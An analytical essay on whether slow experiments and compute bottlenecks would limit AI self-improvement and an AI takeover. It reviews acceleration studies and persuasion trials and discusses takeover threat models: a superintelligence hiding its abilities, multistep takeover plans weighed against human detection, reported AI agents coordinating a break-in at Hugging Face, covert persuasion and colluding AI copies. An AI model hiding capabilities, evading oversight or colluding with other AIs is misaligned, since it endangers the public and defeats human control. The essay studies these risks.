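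In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply in a cell-free mixture, which contains the protein-making machinery of cells but no living cells. The robots tested about 36,000 mixtures in six successive rounds, or roughly 6,000 in parallel per round, and the cost fell by 40%. If a round took a week, the six would take six weeks whether each contained 60 mixtures or 6,000. Using a cell-free mixture also avoided the wait for cells to grow.

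Both groups chose problems with quick reactions and results that a machine can measure as a number. In the ten-year example, their methods would cut the time spent on parallel experiments to almost nothing and perhaps eliminate some sequential rounds as well. Automation would not shorten experiments that depend on a slow biological process, such as ageing in mice.

AI advice is less useful to people who lack practical skill. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial in a real laboratory. They gave 153 novices a set of biology tasks and let some use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual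 tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The result supports Lee's point about tacit knowledge, but only for beginners doing the lab work themselves, and it may already be out of date because current models are much stronger.

### Experiments that run on computers

An experiment in AI research usually means training a model in a new way and measuring how well it performs. An AI can carry out every step itself, without having to grow cells or follow patients. If experiments are only a weak bottleneck in any field outside mathematics, that should be true of AI research.

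In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems choose such experiments. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. For each task, the model under test proposed an experiment, a separate AI system wrote and ran the code, and the model studied the result before proposing the next experiment. The model had 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used to train AI. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding system under the same limits.

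Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt at each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to reaching the expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. A run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. Each run had one chip and did one experiment at a time, so the saving is in sequential work, which extra machines cannot shorten. Lee conceded that smarter people can come up with better experiments, and the 2.3 ratio measures how much that helps. The ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

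In the same study, the models' final scores, regardless of how much computing time they used, have doubled only about every 15 months. So models are quickly getting faster at reaching an expert's level, but their ability to go beyond it is improving more slowly. The tasks also came with a clear, quick measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed it from four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. They found no truly new component in any submission, whether from a model or a human expert, so the 40-hour length of the projects may explain the lack of novelty more than the limits of AI do.

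Looking at Anthropic as a whole, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the comparison is with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

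METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. This is the assessment's most important finding for Lee's argument, but outsiders cannot check it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and the assessment says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

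In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that self-improvement is real but too "lossy" for a fast takeoff. He gave three reasons. AI agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together across many measures. Running thousands of agents in parallel brings diminishing returns because they are so alike that they keep finding the same solutions. And people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

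*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses economists' standard model of the loss from parallel work, in which the rate of progress is proportional to research effort raised to a power λ. A λ below 1 means that researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 0.5, ten times the effort would make progress only about 3.2 times as fast.

Lambert expected progress to be more linear than exponential. A doubling of pace within a year counts against linear progress, but Lambert also expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, and one doubling could be a single jump. His point about narrow scores still has support, since much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. Thomas Kwa, of METR,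 gives a simple case of Amdahl's law. If work other than coding takes half of a team's time and nothing can replace it, even infinitely fast coding can at most double the team's output.

### Computing power as the bottleneck

Experiments on AI models need chips, which are scarce. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much this scarcity holds researchers back. A model improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, Cotra reasons, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. She then assumes researchers' labour L and computing power for experiments K matter equally, so progress on algorithms is proportional to √(L × K). With K unchanged, labour must become four to nine times as productive.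 Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises her estimate to about tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

On these figures, researchers who work ten times as fast improve their models only twice as fast, so experiments limit progress heavily even in a field that needs no laboratory work. The size of the speedup needed to double the rate of progress is very uncertain. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that researchers would need to be only about five times as fast, but he takes an earlier statement by Anthropic to imply about forty times.

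A company can also run more experiments by buying more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a firm whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power. If Anthropic did so, Tadepalli calculates, AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's objection is about computing power for experiments.

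Whether thought can replace experiments in AI research is also a question that economists can put into an equation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write effective research effort as

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight of computing power, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace it. At σ = 0.5 the equation becomes F = 1/(γ/K + (1 − γ)/L), which is Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 it becomes the kind of model Cotra used. The table shows how F changes when labour grows, computing power stays fixed, and the two have equal weights.

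| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labour cannot replace computing power) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58 when they counted computing power directly. But the largest models had also become much larger, so an experiment near that size needed far more computing power than before. When they instead counted how many such experiments a firm could run, they got −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore match either the last row of the table or the first, depending on what counts as an experiment.

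The data are too limited to decide between them. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments nearly constant, and they warn that it could badly distort the second estimate.

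Much depends on whether a small experiment can predict the result of a large one. If a researcher can learn the same thing from a model a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists better extrapolation from small experiments to large ones among the ways around the bottleneck, along with cheaper experiments and algorithms that people can improve without experiments. But it also describes a case in which small experiments are misleading. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively little in small ones, so a team that tested it only at small scale would have underrated it.

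Even if small experiments perfectly predicted the results of large ones, a company would still have to train the final model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts computing power for training as a separate possible bottleneck. Once a company has used up the savings from better research, it can go faster only with more chips, which means building factories to make them and data centres and power stations to run them.

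## Would slow experiments keep an AI from gaining decisive capabilities?

One of Lee's readers on Understanding AI pointed out that an AI slowed down by experiments could still become too powerful to stop if it finished the few it needed before people could respond. The atomic bomb needed very few full-scale tests. American scientists exploded one plutonium device in New Mexico in July 1945. Three weeks later the United States dropped a uranium bomb of a different design on Hiroshima without ever having tested a complete one. The physicists trusted it because they had already measured its parts and materials. The project still took about three years, largely because the factories that produced the uranium and plutonium were so hard to build.

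Another comment on the 2023 essay objected that Lee seemed to treat a danger several years away as no danger at all. The reader wrote that if a CIA analyst discovered a Russian plan to invade the United States, nobody would be reassured to learn that Russia needed a few years to build the weapons. The objection is fair because a delay helps people only if they know about the threat and use the time.

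Bensinger and colleagues expect a superintelligence to hide its abilities until it could strike decisively, so people would not know about them. They accept that testing would slow it down. They write that a car that is 100 times faster does not make a shopping trip 100 times faster, and that a civilisation that thinks 10,000 times faster than ours would also spend time waiting. But they think a superintelligence would favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which can run experiments and build things much faster than human-sized equipment. This would shorten tests of whether the machines work, but not tests of how people and governments react to them. They also write that the faster-thinking civilisation would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week. That figure is a week multiplied by 10,000, so it measures thinking time. Their comparison with the car implies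 that progress would be slower.

### How much power does a takeover need?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes an argument similar to Lee's in his essay *2023: Or, Why I am Not a Doomer* (2026). Ball expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade. He defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, which is different from having knowledge. Ball writes that Aristotle was surely more intelligent than him but would score lower on a biology test. He doubts that a child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle, would have invented all of modern science within a few decades.

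Ball also uses the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that for some processes no calculation can reach the result faster than the process itself. He imagines a dry, mountainous planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He argues that no AI, however intelligent, could work out exactly where the rivers and lakes would be in 50 years, and that it would have to wait and see. Cells and economies are complex systems too, so people learn about them largely by trying things out. Ball's conclusion, like Lee's, depends partly on speed. He would support a ban on AI development if he believed that an AI could master molecular engineering overnight.

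The planet example sets too high a standard. Somebody who wants to control the planet's water does not need to predict every river, because they can wait for the rain and then build a dam. An AI seeking power would likewise only have to be better than its opponents. A reader replied to Ball that the takeover in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, requires only ordinary politicking, an industrial build-up, and biological weapons. Slow discovery offers little protection against an AI that can win with existing kinds of technology.

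The same reader conceded that a takeover seems unlikely if AIs cannot do every economically important job, because they would still need people to survive. One such job is building the machines that print the most advanced chips. This supports Ball, who points out that no single employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC knows how to do everything the company does. But a company could share this tacit knowledge with an AI that worked for it.

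Ball's most persuasive argument is that a takeover involves many difficult steps. The AI would have to raise capital, deal with unpredictable systems, discover well-kept secrets and get past human oversight. He says that it is the combination of these obstacles that makes him confident. Suppose that a plan has n steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and the AI can retry after a failure unless people notice and stop it. If they notice each failure with probability d, and the attempts are independent, the chance of completing the plan is

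[p / (p + (1 − p)d)]ⁿ.

With ten steps and an 80% chance of success at each attempt, the result depends heavily on how often people notice failures.

| Chance that people notice a failure and stop the AI | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 78% |

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a plan's length makes it unlikely to succeed only if failures are easy to notice. Bensinger and colleagues add that an AI could attempt many takeover plans at once and would need only one to work. But more plans would also give people more chances to notice something.

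The need for experiments can help keep an AI from gaining decisive capabilities, because laboratories have staff, suppliers and neighbours who might notice what it is doing. However, Ball has campaigned for automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel. These would speed up science, but with fewer people working in them, they might also weaken the human oversight that his argument partly relies on.

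### Computer security

The need for slow experiments offers very little protection against AI hacking, because an attack on a computer system usually works or fails within seconds. Much of the world's software is available to anyone, so an AI can install a copy and practise on it thousands of times before attacking the real target. Such practice is closer to AlphaZero's games against itself than to an experiment on living cells. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI agents from OpenAI coordinated a break-in in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

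Defenders also get quick feedback, and they can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own programs. They are often slower to install the repairs, because a hospital or power company cannot switch everything off whenever an update arrives. Attackers may not know how the real system differs from their practice copy, and a failed attempt can reveal their presence.

Breaking into computers could bring an AI money, secrets and more computing power, but that may not be enough to overpower all human opposition. An AI that shut down a country's electricity, for example, would endanger the data centres it ran on.

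### Persuasion

An AI that could persuade people to help it would have less need for new technology. In 2023 Lee told a reader on Understanding AI that people who believe in an AI "persuasiveness superpower" misunderstand how persuasion works. He wrote that people are most easily persuaded by someone they trust, and that a meeting works better than a phone call, which works better than text. He thought an AI would be at "a huge disadvantage" because it starts with no friends and cannot meet anyone face to face.

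Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Paid participants rated a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent hours preparing. The AIs still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

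The AIs' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can provide. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made them write at human speed and length, the AIs' advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An AI would not need a long programme of psychological research to gain this kind of advantage.

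Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AIs and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the humans. Researchers can measure an immediate change of mind in about 15 minutes and run thousands of conversations in parallel, but they need months to find out which changes last. An AI that wanted lasting loyalty would also have to wait for that evidence.

An AI would also have to get people to listen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent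 of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot may have had few opportunities to argue, but a real one would face the same difficulty because, as Velez and colleagues point out, chatbots cannot force their users into a debate.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a political party, but it hardly makes AI persuasion a decisive capability. In November 2026, Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* found no evidence that the advantage seen in studies had carried over to the real world.

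Lee was wrong to think that text alone would put an AI at a disadvantage, at least against human strangers who are also limited to text. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments don't settle his point about trust, because the humans in them were strangers too. That point may also matter less than it did in 2023, now that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Nobody in these studies was asked to do something dangerous for an AI. On the other hand, averages across thousands of people are weak evidence about whether an AI could recruit the one employee whose password it needed.

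### Resources and the wartime scientists

Lee also doubts a takeover for reasons that do not depend on experiments. In the Understanding AI review of 2025, he writes that chess players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. But a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which would not want to give up their power.

Lee's historical examples are the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the mathematicians at Bletchley Park, who broke German codes. They helped win the Second World War, but none of the scientists he names gained much political power. Lee argues that their ideas were useless until governments mobilised enormous resources, so the ideas strengthened the leaders who already controlled those resources. He adds in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie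 plots* (Understanding AI, August 2024) that Alan Turing depended on the work of thousands of other people at Bletchley Park.

Most of these scientists wanted their governments to win, so their obedience is weak evidence of how an AI with different aims would behave. The physicist Leo Szilard is a better example for Lee. In July 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. About 70 colleagues signed, but the petition did not change the decision. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist on the project, had more influence. He secretly gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Fuchs went to prison and never held power himself, as Lee would expect, but his position on the project had let him change the balance between the world's two strongest states.

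An AI's lack of resources may also be temporary. A reader of the 2023 essay suggested that it could earn money and pay people to act for it. Ball himself imagines a future version of Claude built into so much of America's infrastructure that turning it off is almost unthinkable. Such an AI would already have many of the resources Lee expects its opponents to hold, having gained them by being useful.

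### Rival AIs and head starts

Lee points out that a person can keep a chess program from humiliating them if they run another copy and play its moves. He expects people to defend themselves against a rogue AI in the same way. He thinks the first superhuman AI will probably be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people, and that rival companies will catch up within months. The important comparison is therefore between the best AI and "humans advised by the second-best AI".

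Lee also argues in the 2024 essay that AI will not suddenly take over its own development. Meta was already using its Llama models to help train new ones, and he counted more than 30 examples of this in its paper on Llama 3.1. Yet the paper credited or thanked 736 people, compared with about 170 for Llama 2. Lee expects no sudden jump in productivity when AI takes over the remaining work, because AI will already be doing most of the work by then.

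Amdahl's law suggests that slow experiments would not keep an AI from gaining decisive capabilities. If AI does its share instantly, the work goes ten times faster when people do a tenth of it and a hundred times faster when they do a hundredth. Automating the last few human tasks can therefore speed up the work more than automating all the earlier ones, an objection a reader of the Understanding AI essay also raised. Scarce computing power could still prevent this speedup.

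Lee also argues in that essay that there will be many copies of any powerful AI. One copy cannot efficiently use all the available computing power, so a company will run many and sell access to customers. But the company might profit more by keeping most of the copies for its own research and pulling further ahead of its rivals. The copies might also cooperate. One of Lee's readers imagined millions of them working towards a shared goal, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did coordinate.

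Lee answers that people can give different copies different goals by changing their instructions or training. But he also agrees that developers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they intend, so the defending copies might have the same hidden faults as the rogue one. An AI from another company would be less likely to share those faults, so Lee's argument depends on rivals staying close behind the leading developer.

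Slow experiments limit a leading AI's advantage over its rivals by slowing technological progress. If a rival is L months behind and technology is advancing at r times its present speed, the leader's advantage equals L × r months of progress at today's speed. At the tenfold speed that Amodei forecasts for biology, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's speed. At Bensinger and colleagues' two hundred years a week, it would equal about 2,600 years, and advice from the second-best AI would be almost useless. But slow experiments alone would only postpone a takeover by an AI that had no serious rivals and could wait.

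Some people who take the danger seriously also think extra time would reduce it. A commenter on Bensinger and colleagues' essay guessed that a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level AIs before superintelligence arrived. But the calculation above depends on the rival staying three months behind. If the leading company uses its better AI to speed up its own research, the gap will grow.

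Even a fixed gap could be dangerous if the leader finished a weapon that nobody could defend against. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not gain control of the world. But it had only a few bombs at first, and it never tried to use them to do so.
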